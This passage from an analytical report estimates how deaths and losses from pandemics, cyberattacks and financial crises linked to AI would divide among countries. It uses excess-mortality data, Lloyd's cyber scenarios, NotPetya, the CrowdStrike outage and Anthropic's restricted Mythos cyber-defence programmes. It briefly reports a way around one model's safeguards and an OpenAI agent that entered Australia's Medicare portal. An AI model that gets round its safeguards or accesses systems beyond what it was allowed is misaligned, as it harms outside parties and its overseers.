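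The estimate for excess deaths worldwide is 14.83 million, with a 95% interval from 13.23 million to 16.58 million. The United States had 932,000 of these deaths, or 6.3% of the total, and 4.2% of the world's people, so its relative exposure was about 1.5. Combining the extremes of the US and worldwide intervals gives a range of 1.3 to 1.7. India's relative exposure was about 1.8, but its estimate of 4.74 million deaths could be off by more than a million in either direction.

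China, the other leading host of AI developers, is home to most people in the WHO's Western Pacific region, which had almost no excess deaths over the two years. China's relative exposure must therefore have been close to zero, at least until the wave that followed the end of its strict controls in late 2022, which these figures do not cover.

PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, a release from the WHO's office for the Americas, breaks down a slightly earlier version of the total by national income. High-income countries had 15% of the excess deaths, upper-middle-income countries 28%, lower-middle-income countries 53% and low-income countries 4%. High-income countries have roughly 16% of the world's people, so their excess death rate was about average. Low-income countries have somewhat under 10% of the world's people, so their share of the deaths was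 only about half their share of the population.

Using confirmed deaths would badly distort the estimate. Governments had reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, little more than a third of estimated excess deaths. The United States had confirmed a little over 800,000, about 15% of the reported total, which would make its relative exposure 3.5. Confirmed counts make countries that test widely and keep good records look worst hit. In the African region, estimated excess deaths were eight times the reported number, while in much of Western Europe the two numbers were close.

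Estimates of excess deaths can also be wrong, because they depend on an estimate of normal deaths. Msemburi and colleagues first calculated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany, then corrected the figure to 122,000 after finding that adjustments to earlier data had made the expected number of deaths too low. The correction lowered Germany's relative exposure from about 1.2 to about 0.8, which is from above the world average to below it.

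### Why wealth protected less against COVID-19

Age explains much of the difference. The 1918 influenza mostly killed young adults, whereas COVID-19 was deadliest to old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries. Msemburi and colleagues compare Germany and Iran, which both had about 83 million people in 2019. Germany had almost 2.5 times as many deaths that year, mainly because its population was older.

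Dividing excess deaths by expected deaths, instead of by population, roughly allows for age. The world's excess was about 13% of expected deaths over the two years. Some 2.9 million Americans die in a normal year, so the American excess was about 16%. That is about 1.2 times the world figure, compared with 1.5 times when excess deaths are divided by population. Age therefore seems to account for about half of the gap between the American excess death rate and the world average.

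Evidence from Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, is consistent with this. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone* reports that the virus infected a large part of the population but caused only about 5.8% of deaths among people over 30 between 2020 and 2022. The uncertainty interval runs from 1.3% to 12.8%, so this is weak support. The WHO estimates that the country had 95 excess deaths per 100,000 people of all ages over two years, half the world average.

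Covid vaccines were not available to the public until December 2020. Before then, rich countries could pay for better hospital care but could not vaccinate their populations. Rich economies also have more travel and contact between people, which helps a disease spread. Barro and colleagues think this happened in 1918 too, but that it only partly offset the benefits of better health services.

A population's age and wealth do not fully determine its excess deaths. Japan is rich and has one of the oldest populations in the world, yet it had few excess deaths in either year. The United States probably could have lowered its relative exposure with different policies, so an analyst who uses the figure of 1.5 for another pandemic assumes that the country would respond in much the same way.

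### How far unequal vaccine supply changed the toll

Vaccines saved many millions of lives in 2021, and rich countries got them first. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of transmission to data from 185 countries and territories, then ran it without vaccines. Based on officially reported deaths, they estimate that the first year of vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths. The international vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX aimed to cover 20% of the population by the end of 2021, and the WHO aimed for 40%, but the world missed both targets because of shortages.

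In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (2022), Moore, Hill and colleagues report that some countries had by then vaccinated more than 90% of adults and others less than 2%. They modelled 152 countries and found that sharing vaccines more widely would have lowered the total burden of disease worldwide.

*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* examines 20 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. If they had vaccinated people at the daily rate of selected rich countries, they could have averted 54% to 94% of their COVID-19 deaths in the period studied. Receiving the same number of doses earlier would have averted 6% to 50%. These countries would have needed extra restrictions that cut transmission by 15% to 70% to make up for the missing vaccines.

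These results cover only some countries in early 2021, but they allow a rough estimate of how unequal supply affected national shares of deaths. About 70% of the excess deaths estimated by the WHO occurred in 2021, and countries in the two lower income groups had 57% of the total for 2020 and 2021. If better supply had halved their deaths in 2021, the world toll would have been about a fifth lower. With American deaths unchanged, US relative exposure would have risen from 1.5 to about 1.9. Unequal supply thus made the pandemic deadlier and reduced rich countries' share of the deaths.

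Rich countries may have harmed themselves by not sharing more vaccines. According to *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19*, every dollar that advanced economies spent on vaccinating people in poorer ones prevented $28 of economic loss in the advanced economies. This estimate deserves caution because it comes from simple linear modelling, and the same work gives 17 million excess deaths by December 2020, almost four times the WHO's figure for that whole year.

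### Islands, borders and preparedness scores

A country that keeps a disease out has no deaths from it, whatever the age or income of its population. In 1918 Australia quickly imposed a quarantine and recorded no influenza deaths that year. The disease arrived in 1919, but Australia's total death rate was only 0.28%, compared with 0.69% in New Zealand and 3.36% in South Africa.

Islands did well again in the COVID-19 pandemic. *No Place to Hide?* puts their excess mortality at 64.8 per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. It also warns that islands can depend on imported food and energy, so those that escape infection may still be vulnerable to the disruption that follows.

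Islands are not protected if infected ships can land. The 1918 pandemic killed about 5% of the people in Fiji, 10% in Tahiti and around 20% in Western Samoa, according to *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005). Western Samoa's relative exposure was therefore about 10, among the highest on record for any country or territory.

A government also has to act before it knows much about the disease. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* concludes from modelling that border closure is a reasonable option for island nations, and that even a failed closure can buy time to prepare hospitals and vaccinate essential staff. But it advises well-organised governments to assume a fairly high chance of closing too late or failing to keep the disease out. An analyst estimating the deaths averted should therefore multiply the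 benefit of closure by the probability that it works.

Preparedness scores are a poor substitute for this kind of estimate. The Global Health Security Index rates how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It ranked the United States first in 2019, shortly before a pandemic that killed Americans at 1.5 times the world rate. Island nations generally scored worse than other countries but had a third of the excess mortality. The index covers laboratories, plans and staff, which may well save lives when other things are equal, but not whether a government will close the border in time or whether people will accept a vaccine. A high score is therefore no reason to lower a country's predicted share of deaths.

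### From one pandemic to an expected loss

A government deciding how much risk to run needs an average over all the pandemics that might happen. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, calculated one for influenza with a method from the insurance industry. They estimated a function r(s), the probability that in a given year a pandemic kills more than s people in every 10,000. The expected death rate is the area under the curve:

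expected deaths per 10,000 people = ∫₀^∞ r(s) ds

If there were a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that killed 20 in 10,000 people, and no other risk, the area would be 0.01 × 20, or 0.2. Fan and colleagues fitted their curve to influenza pandemics since the 1700s and to insurance models, one of which estimated the annual risk of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1%. They estimate an average of 720,000 deaths a year, most of them from rare and severe pandemics.

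| Income group | Expected deaths a year | Share of deaths | Expected loss as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120,000 | 17% | 1.1% |
| Lower-middle | 390,000 | 54% | 1.6% |
| Upper-middle | 180,000 | 25% | 1.0% |
| High | 28,000 | 4% | 0.3% |
| World | 720,000 | 100% | 0.6% |

High-income countries have a relative exposure of about 0.25 here, close to the American figure for 1918 and far below their own figure for COVID-19. This is unsurprising, since the model is of influenza and was published before COVID-19. The last column includes the monetary value of deaths, which is set higher where incomes are higher. High-income countries bear about a third of the monetary loss, despite having only 4% of the deaths, because they earn about two-thirds of the world's income.

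Fan and colleagues also used India's share of deaths in the 1918 pandemic to check an estimate of the worldwide total. A common minimum estimate was 20 million deaths worldwide, and separate evidence put India's deaths at 14 million. Together, these figures would mean that India had more than 70% of the deaths with 18% of the world's people. They thought this implausible and concluded that the world total was probably much higher. *Global health 2050* describes newer simulations of tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics, which could eventually provide a range of outcomes for each country.

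The analyst should add up expected deaths across pandemics before calculating each country's relative exposure. Averaging the relative exposures from past pandemics gives the wrong result because severe pandemics account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which kills 15 million people including 930,000 Americans, and a 0.5% chance of one like 1918, which kills 150 million including 1.7 million Americans. The world's expected loss is 900,000 deaths a year, of which 17,800, or 2%, are American, so US relative exposure is about 0.5. A simple average of the US relative exposures in the two pandemics, 1.5 and 0.25, would have given almost 0.9.

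On these numbers, uneven harm widens the national-global gap for the United States. But this result depends on the assumption that deaths in a very severe pandemic would divide among countries as they did in the 1918 influenza pandemic. If they divided as COVID-19 deaths did, US relative exposure would be 1.5 throughout. Two pandemics a century apart are too few to show which pattern is more likely.

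### What a COVID-sized pandemic is worth to the United States

For a repeat of COVID-19 alone, the claim fails for the United States. The gap for safety spending, 1/h, would be 16, compared with 24 for extinction, so American interests would be closer to the world's than they are over extinction. If deaths divided among countries as they did in the 1918 pandemic, the gap would be about 95.

The United States also has a large stake in absolute terms. Shulman and Thornley argue that preventing another COVID-19 would by itself justify their pandemic measures. For this to hold, the measures must cut the annual risk of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider easy to achieve. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has come about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%, so the measures would need to prevent only one in five such pandemics.

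The estimate of the benefit is probably low, because its figure for the cost of COVID-19 assumed 625,000 American deaths, and confirmed deaths have since passed 1.2 million. The argument also uses only the frequency and cost of something that has already happened, so it doesn't rely on forecasts of unprecedented disasters.

### What an engineered pathogen would change

A pandemic that AI helped to cause might involve an engineered pathogen, one altered in a laboratory. Shulman and Thornley cite several forecasts of such pandemics. Figures from the forecasting site Metaculus imply a 7.6% chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen will cut the human population by at least a tenth within five years. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 10% chance that one would kill at least a billion people by 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction.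 None of these forecasts covers how the deaths would divide among countries, so an analyst has to work that out from the formula.

The place of release affects the share of people infected in each country. Countries that a natural pandemic reaches late have time to watch, close their borders and wait for a vaccine. If an attacker released a pathogen in the host country, or one leaked from a laboratory there, people in that country would have the least warning. The country's advantage in medicine might then help little in the first wave.

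Age could matter more or less than it did with COVID-19. A pathogen equally deadly at every age would remove the disadvantage that rich countries had because of their older populations, and make the division of deaths more like that of 1918. Very high fatality rates also narrow the differences between countries. If a pandemic killed a quarter of the world's people, no country's relative exposure could exceed 4, because no country can lose more than its whole population.

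Access to vaccines and treatment probably matters most. Shulman and Thornley report that scientists already alter pathogens in ways that make them more resistant to treatment. If no vaccine or treatment worked against a pathogen, rich countries would lose most of their protection. The table reuses the invented countries and the disease that is equally deadly at all ages, and changes only the deaths averted.

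| | Deaths in the rich country | Deaths in the poor country | Rich country's relative exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country averts 60%, poor country 10% | 200,000 | 630,000 | 0.48 |
| Rich country averts 90%, poor country 10% | 50,000 | 630,000 | 0.15 |
| Both avert 90% | 50,000 | 70,000 | 0.83 |
| Neither averts any | 500,000 | 700,000 | 0.83 |

AI might change these numbers by speeding up vaccine design. If only the rich country got the faster vaccine, as in the second row, total deaths would fall by 150,000, but the rich country's relative exposure would drop to 0.15, giving its government even less selfish reason to worry about a pandemic. If both countries got it, as in the third row, total deaths would fall by 710,000 and the two countries' interests would be more closely aligned. Faster design alone would not get the vaccine to both countries, because factories still have to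 make the doses and governments still decide who gets them first.

International rules could change who gets vaccines first. In May 2025, the WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement under which participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of them as donations. They left the details to an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect until they adopt the annex and 60 countries ratify both. The United States, which had announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, did not take part in the final negotiations. Until such rules bind the main producers, an analyst should assume that a host country with its own vaccine factories will serve its own people first, and estimate its deaths averted on that basis.

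## Estimating how damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure would divide

How a cyberattack's harm divides among countries depends mainly on whether the attacker targets one country or software that many countries use. An attack that exploits a flaw in shared software can harm users in any country. WannaCry, a malicious program that locked the files on Windows computers in 2017, affected 99 countries, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. It disrupted Britain's National Health Service, the Spanish phone company Telefónica, Renault in France and FedEx in the United States.

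An attack on one country's grid, water supply or hospitals does nearly all its direct damage in that country. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine for up to six hours, and caused no outages elsewhere. The victim's national share of the direct harm is then close to 100%, and its relative exposure is near its maximum. For the United States, with 4.2% of the world's people, that maximum is about 24.

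### Four things to estimate

The direct loss in one country is roughly

loss = D × r × f × t

D is the daily output that depends on the system, r is the share of the system that the attack reaches, f is the share of that part whose defences fail, and t is the number of days repairs take. The value of r depends on what the attacker targets. If the target is one country's grid, r is zero in every other country. If the attack exploits a flaw in shared software, r is the share of a country's system that runs the software.

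When the formula is used to estimate deaths, D is the number of people who would die each day without the service. The formula treats every day of failure as equally harmful, but a hospital with a generator may lose no patients on the first day of a blackout and many once the fuel runs out. The formula also leaves out delayed effects, such as crop losses after a long power failure.

Suppose the world consists of a rich country that produces $20 billion a day and a poor one that produces $5 billion. Half of the rich country's output depends on some computer system, but only a fifth of the poor country's does. The same software runs half of the system in each country. Defences fail on 60% of the machines an attack reaches, or on 20% if an AI tool has found and fixed flaws beforehand. Repairs take 4 days in the rich country and 10 in the poor one.

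| | Loss in the rich country | Loss in the poor country | Rich country's relative exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in shared software, no early fixes | $12 billion | $3 billion | 1.0 |
| Same flaw, only the rich country fixes early | $4 billion | $3 billion | 0.71 |
| Same flaw, both fix early | $4 billion | $1 billion | 1.0 |
| Attack on the rich country's whole system, no early fixes | $24 billion | none | 1.25 |
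| Attack on the poor country's whole system, no early fixes | none | $6 billion | 0 |

Relative exposure here is a country's share of the monetary loss divided by its share of world output. Its share of world output is about equal to its share of the monetary loss from extinction if the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income.

When nobody fixes the flaw early, the rich country's faster repairs exactly offset its heavier dependence. The two won't cancel exactly in real countries, but they do have opposite effects. People tend to stress slow repairs and weak defences if they expect poor countries to suffer most, and dependence if they expect rich ones to.

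With these numbers, if attacks strike one country at a time, the rich country's overall relative exposure is above 1 if attackers choose it more than half the time and below 1 if they choose it less often. Little good evidence exists on how often attackers capable of a catastrophe would choose each country. A wealthy host country is an obvious target for extortion and for hostile states, which is some reason not to assume it would escape.

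### The Lloyd's payments scenario

The most detailed published estimate by country concerns shared infrastructure. Lloyd’s (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payments system. The results cover 107 countries and three levels of severity:

| Severity | Probability | World loss over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
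| Severe | 0.50% | about $9 trillion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

The published summary does not give the middle loss, but it can be calculated from the probability-weighted average of the three losses, which Lloyd's puts at $3.5 trillion. Multiplying that average by the total probability of 3.94% gives an expected loss of about $140 billion.

Lloyd's presents these probabilities as chances over the next five years, but also describes the 3.32% event as a "1 in 30-year" one. An event with a 1 in 30 chance each year has about a 16% chance of happening over five years. If the figures are annual, the expected loss over five years is nearly five times as large, but its division among countries stays the same.

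The United States bears $1.1 trillion of the average loss, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. The next table compares these losses with output in 2023 at market exchange rates.

| | Share of the world's loss | Share of world output | Loss as a share of one year's own output | Relative exposure, in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 26% | 4.0% | 1.2 |
| China | 13% | 17% | 2.6% | 0.8 |
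| Japan | 6% | 4% | 4.8% | 1.4 |
| Everyone else | 49% | 53% | 3.1% | 0.9 |

The United States has the largest loss mostly because it has the largest economy. Relative to output, Japan loses more.

Africa would lose $41.6 billion, about 1.5% of its yearly output. That is less than $30 per person, compared with about $3,300 per American. Some African countries may be missing from the 107, so the true figure could be higher. Even so, this scenario is a clear case in which a poorer region would not suffer most.

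The model's assumptions explain much of this pattern. *Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, assumes that service economies depend more on information technology than economies built on farming or heavy industry. The model also accounts for how much people in each country shop online and how productive its financial sector is. It simulates how the damage would spread through industries and supply chains, adds up the losses by country, and assumes a full recovery by the third year.

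The scenario measures harm by gross domestic product, so it does not count deaths. That may be reasonable for a payments failure, but the same method would miss most of the harm from a long failure of water or hospital systems. All three severities assume an attack on payments everywhere, so the results cannot be used for an attack on one country. Lloyd's acknowledges that cyber losses are hard to model because there are few precedents and little public data by country. It also says that payment firms mostly run their own software, so only an extremely sophisticated attack could do this much damage.

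AI may have weakened that last safeguard since 2023 by making it easier to find flaws in many different systems at once. This would raise the probabilities, but it would change the shares only if some countries' defences improved more than others'.

A little over half of the expected loss here comes from the mildest case, whereas rare and severe pandemics caused most of the expected deaths in the influenza model of Fan and colleagues. Only the extreme case passes the $10 trillion threshold that Bostrom and Ćirković set for a global catastrophe. An analyst studying only catastrophes of that size should use the country losses for the extreme case rather than the averages, because the division among countries may change as the damage grows.

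If the averages are right, uneven harm slightly narrows the national-global gap for the United States and widens it for China. Measured in money, the US gap for safety spending is 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2, compared with 3.8 for extinction. China's gap is about 7.4, compared with 5.9 for extinction. So the claim would hold for only one of the two leading hosts of AI developers. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty in the model.

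### NotPetya, which started in Ukraine

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The United States, Britain and several other governments blamed Russia's military, but Russia denied responsibility. Browne Jacobson describes NotPetya as malware hidden in legitimate software that spread rapidly through trusted networks and left victims with no working way to recover their data. The software was an accounting program that firms used for Ukrainian taxes, so NotPetya at first resembled an attack on one country, then a failure of shared systems as it spread.

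Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed an estimate of $10 billion for the worldwide damage. Nobody has published a full division by country. Ukrainian officials put their country's loss at around 0.5% of gross domestic product, or about $560 million. On these figures, Ukraine bore nearly 6% of the damage with 0.14% of world output, so its relative exposure, measured in money, was about 40.

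For other countries, the best clues are the losses of individual companies:

| Company | Headquarters | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | United States | $870 million |
| FedEx | United States | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | France | $384 million |
| Maersk | Denmark | $300 million |
| Mondelez | United States | $188 million |

Maersk alone bore 3% of the worldwide loss, while Denmark produced about 0.4% of world output, so Denmark's relative exposure was at least 7 if the whole loss counts as Danish. The three American companies together bore about 15% of the loss. The United States produced 24% of world output, so its relative exposure was at least 0.6. The true figure is probably higher, since many smaller firms never disclosed their losses.

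A company's headquarters is a rough guide to where the harm fell. Most of FedEx's loss occurred at TNT Express, a subsidiary run from the Netherlands. Counting lost production, as Lloyd's does, would put much of that loss in the Netherlands and the other countries where TNT operated, while counting losses to shareholders would put it mainly in the United States. Either method is defensible, but a country's share of the gain from AI has to be measured the same way.

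Early figures from the security company ESET put about 80% of infected computers in Ukraine, although the country had under a tenth of the financial loss. ESET could see only its own customers' computers, which may have exaggerated Ukraine's share. But the two measures would differ even with perfect data, because a computer in a global shipping firm supports far more output than one in a small Ukrainian office.

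Countries mostly escaped damage if few of their companies had offices or suppliers linked to Ukraine. Distance from Ukraine gave little protection, and the malware disrupted Maersk terminals on several continents. Russia's hostile relations with Ukraine did not protect it either, and the Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack. Luck shortened some repairs. Maersk rebuilt its network from a copy of essential data that survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine offline before the malware could reach it.

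The harm then spread from the infected firms to their customers. The economists Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva found that when the customers' losses were included, the total fall in profits was about four times the fall at the infected firms alone. A list of infected companies therefore leaves out most of the damage and probably gives a wrong picture of where it fell.

Lloyd's model would not have predicted this division. It assigns losses according to each country's dependence on digital services, which would give Ukraine roughly its tiny share of world output. The model was never meant for an attack aimed at one country, so this isn't a failure, but it does limit how analysts can use it. According to Browne Jacobson, the modellers also considered NotPetya and WannaCry when they built the scenario, so even a close match would have been weak evidence for the model.

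### The CrowdStrike outage, which nobody aimed

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. No one chose the targets, so the outage shows how harm divides when it depends only on who runs the software, when their machines are on and how fast they can repair them.

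The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Kovrr, a firm that models cyber risk, put the loss to the British economy at £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion. These come to roughly 0.02% of American output and 0.07% of British output, which would make Britain's exposure three or four times that of the United States. The difference could easily be an artefact, because one estimate covers 500 companies and the other a whole economy, and the two firms used different methods. No estimate seems to apply the same scope and method to every country.

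The CrowdStrike outage had little effect in China. Few Chinese organisations use CrowdStrike, partly because the government has pushed them towards domestic suppliers, and most of the reported trouble there was at foreign businesses. Russia was largely unaffected for similar reasons. China bears 13% of the loss in the Lloyd's scenario, but its direct share would probably be much smaller if American security software failed. Its direct share would be much larger if the flaw were in software that only Chinese organisations used.

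The time of day also affected which computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, when it was early afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York, and computers that were switched off or offline throughout that period escaped. Staff often had to repair the crashed machines one at a time. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its customers' affected software was running again within a week. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover and put its cost at $500 million, while other American airlines recovered much sooner. Repair times can evidently vary as much between companies in one country as an analyst might expect them to vary between countries.

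NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage each cost about $10 billion, a thousandth of the catastrophe threshold. They help show which links spread the damage, but they are much less useful for predicting each country's share of the harm in a disaster a thousand times larger, because companies can borrow staff, machines and supplies from unaffected neighbours in a small incident but not in a widespread one.

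### Who got Claude Mythos first

Early access to an AI system that finds software flaws lowers the harm for whoever has it, somewhat as early access to a vaccine does. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, on the grounds that it could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to selected defenders instead.

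Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the first partners, all of them American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* describes the whole group as mostly based in the United States.

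Until June, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States publicly known to have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*, an article on the Croatian technology site Bug. The institute had judged in April that Mythos could carry out attacks that would take experts days of work. It later said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump in ability or the start of a faster trend.

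Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere objected to being left out. Business Standard reports that many of them asked for access, or at least for briefings on the flaws Mythos found. Officials from the European Commission went to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. A regulator that does not know about a flaw cannot check whether its banks are exposed to it.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and health systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to Business Standard, the Financial Times listed the new countries as Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. NATO, the European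 Union's cybersecurity agency and the payments network SWIFT also joined. None of the listed countries is in Africa or Latin America, and China is not among them.

Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that complying meant switching both off for everyone. The company's other models stayed available. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the flaws found with that technique were minor and that other public models could find them too.

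American defenders got Mythos 5 back first. In late June the US government allowed its release to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The export controls ended on June 30, but the security news site The Record reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted American organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access at home and abroad.

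HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that the order barred even the security agencies of Australia, a close American ally, from working with Mythos. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the United States should not have withheld the tool from the partners it relies on for intelligence.

Access widened again in the autumn. On October 6 Anthropic merged its programmes for defenders into one with three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out:

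- **Defense Access** covers tasks such as investigating incidents and checking for flaws. Companies, universities, governments and operators of critical infrastructure can apply.
- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the applicant has permission to test.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test power grids, telephone networks, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

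The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. Without access to the programme, safeguards blocked all 50 attempts. The model completed four with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. Because the operations were simulated attacks, these figures are weak evidence about ordinary repair work, but a grid operator that wants to know whether an attack on it would succeed gains much more from the higher tiers. A foreign operator's access to the highest tier now depends on a review in which the American government takes part.

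The latest change again favoured the host country. On November 30, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified American public bodies through a government cloud service run by American citizens, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

### Does a head start shift the harm abroad?

In the invented example, early fixes made only in the rich country cut the world's loss from $15 billion to $7 billion. The poor country still loses $3 billion, but its share of the harm rises from 20% to 43%. Nobody is worse off, but the rich country's government has a weaker selfish reason to worry about the attack.

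The poor country could also become worse off in absolute terms, if attackers who find the rich country too difficult turn to easier targets. Criminals after money are more likely to switch than a state with one particular enemy. An attacker who wanted to do the most damage might not switch, since in the example a full attack on the rich country would still cost it $8 billion after the early fixes, while an attack on the poor country would cost $6 billion.

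Which countries benefit depends largely on what the defenders repair. JPMorganChase's repairs to its own systems benefit the bank and its customers, but every country can install the repairs that Microsoft, Apple or the Linux Foundation makes to software used worldwide. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and the repair is as useful in Kenya as in the United States. Such repairs are a global public good, unlike a national stockpile of vaccine. The choice of the first partners therefore disadvantaged other countries less than the partners' nationality suggests.

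The benefit abroad depends on developers writing repairs and organisations installing them. Organisations with old equipment and few staff will be slow to install repairs, and may not do so until long after the flaw has become public. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reported in June that developers had fixed only 14% of the critical flaws Mythos had found, and that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's claims about the model.

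By July, some of Anthropic's partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the company thinks the real number is at least five times higher. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had still not achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and began a programme to help defend power grids, water systems and transport. Finding flaws is now easier than repairing them, so countries with more engineers to make repairs could become better protected than others even if all had the same AI.

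The head start may also be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Bug's article reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had similar abilities. An analyst could model early access as a lower failure rate f for the host country for about a year, then let the difference between countries shrink as fast as the slower ones install fixes.

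### The builder's country is exposed too

In The Wire China, the management scholar S. Alex Yang and the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang warn Americans that being first does not make them safe. An attacker needs only one flaw, so a defender has to find and repair all of them, and companies may take months or years to update old systems. Models from other countries might also find flaws that Mythos missed, even if they are weaker overall.

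Yang and Zhang's second argument is that trade would spread the harm. If an attack paralysed China's energy system and shut its factories, the rest of the world would soon run short of medicines and industrial parts, much as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that the United States and China both have strong reasons to negotiate. NotPetya partly supports their argument, since the companies with the largest known losses were far from Ukraine and at least one victim was Russian.

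Restricting access abroad can also hurt defenders at home. Many American security teams employ foreign citizens. One customer complained in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that a blunt restriction can "slow patching" and "fracture teams". American companies also rely on foreign suppliers that the June order cut off from the newest models.

This evidence shows that the host country's share of the harm is well above zero, but not whether its relative exposure is below 1. Lloyd's scenario puts the United States at 1.2 before any head start, and the three American companies' losses from NotPetya only establish a minimum of 0.6. If a head start cut the American loss by two-thirds, as in the invented example, and left every other country's loss unchanged, the United States' relative exposure would fall from 1.2 to about 0.5.

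Harm can also fall entirely outside the host country. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, an American company, gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia heard about it only in September. The incident was tiny compared with a catastrophe, and like most tiny events it affected a single country. But the direct harm was an externality, because Australians had no part in deciding how OpenAI tested or supervised the agent. The delay also matters for estimates, because repairs cannot start until someone knows they are needed. Unless Australian officials had noticed the intrusion themselves, the wait for word from abroad added about three months to the repair time.

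## Estimating how losses from a financial crisis would divide

The 2008 financial crisis began in the United States, but Latvia, Ukraine and Iceland suffered much deeper recessions. A country's share of the losses depended less on how close it was to the origin than on what its banks owned, what its factories sold, how much it had borrowed abroad and whether its government could still borrow. There seems to be no published estimate of how the losses from a crisis caused by AI would divide among countries, so an analyst has to start from 2008 and ask what AI would change.

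### How AI could start or worsen a crisis

AI could contribute to a crisis without malfunctioning. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model financial firms under stress as choosing whether to run, by selling assets or withdrawing money, or to stay and wait for the panic to pass. The better choice depends on what the other firms do.

Suppose an asset will be worth 100 if the panic passes. A firm that sells now gets 95, and a firm that waits while the others sell gets 70. If it thinks the others will sell with probability q, waiting is worth

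100 × (1 − q) + 70 × q = 100 − 30q

This is less than 95 once q is above 1/6, so a firm may sell even when it thinks a collapse is unlikely. Firms with different information reach that point at different times, and some buy while others sell, but firms whose models learned from the same data may all reach it together. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to calm small shocks, because well-informed firms can see that they will pass, and to make large shocks faster and more severe.

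Regulators share the concern about common models. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, examined firms' reliance on a few outside AI suppliers, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes. Research by the European Central Bank (ECB) found that firms using AI for different tasks can still share a risk through a common supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

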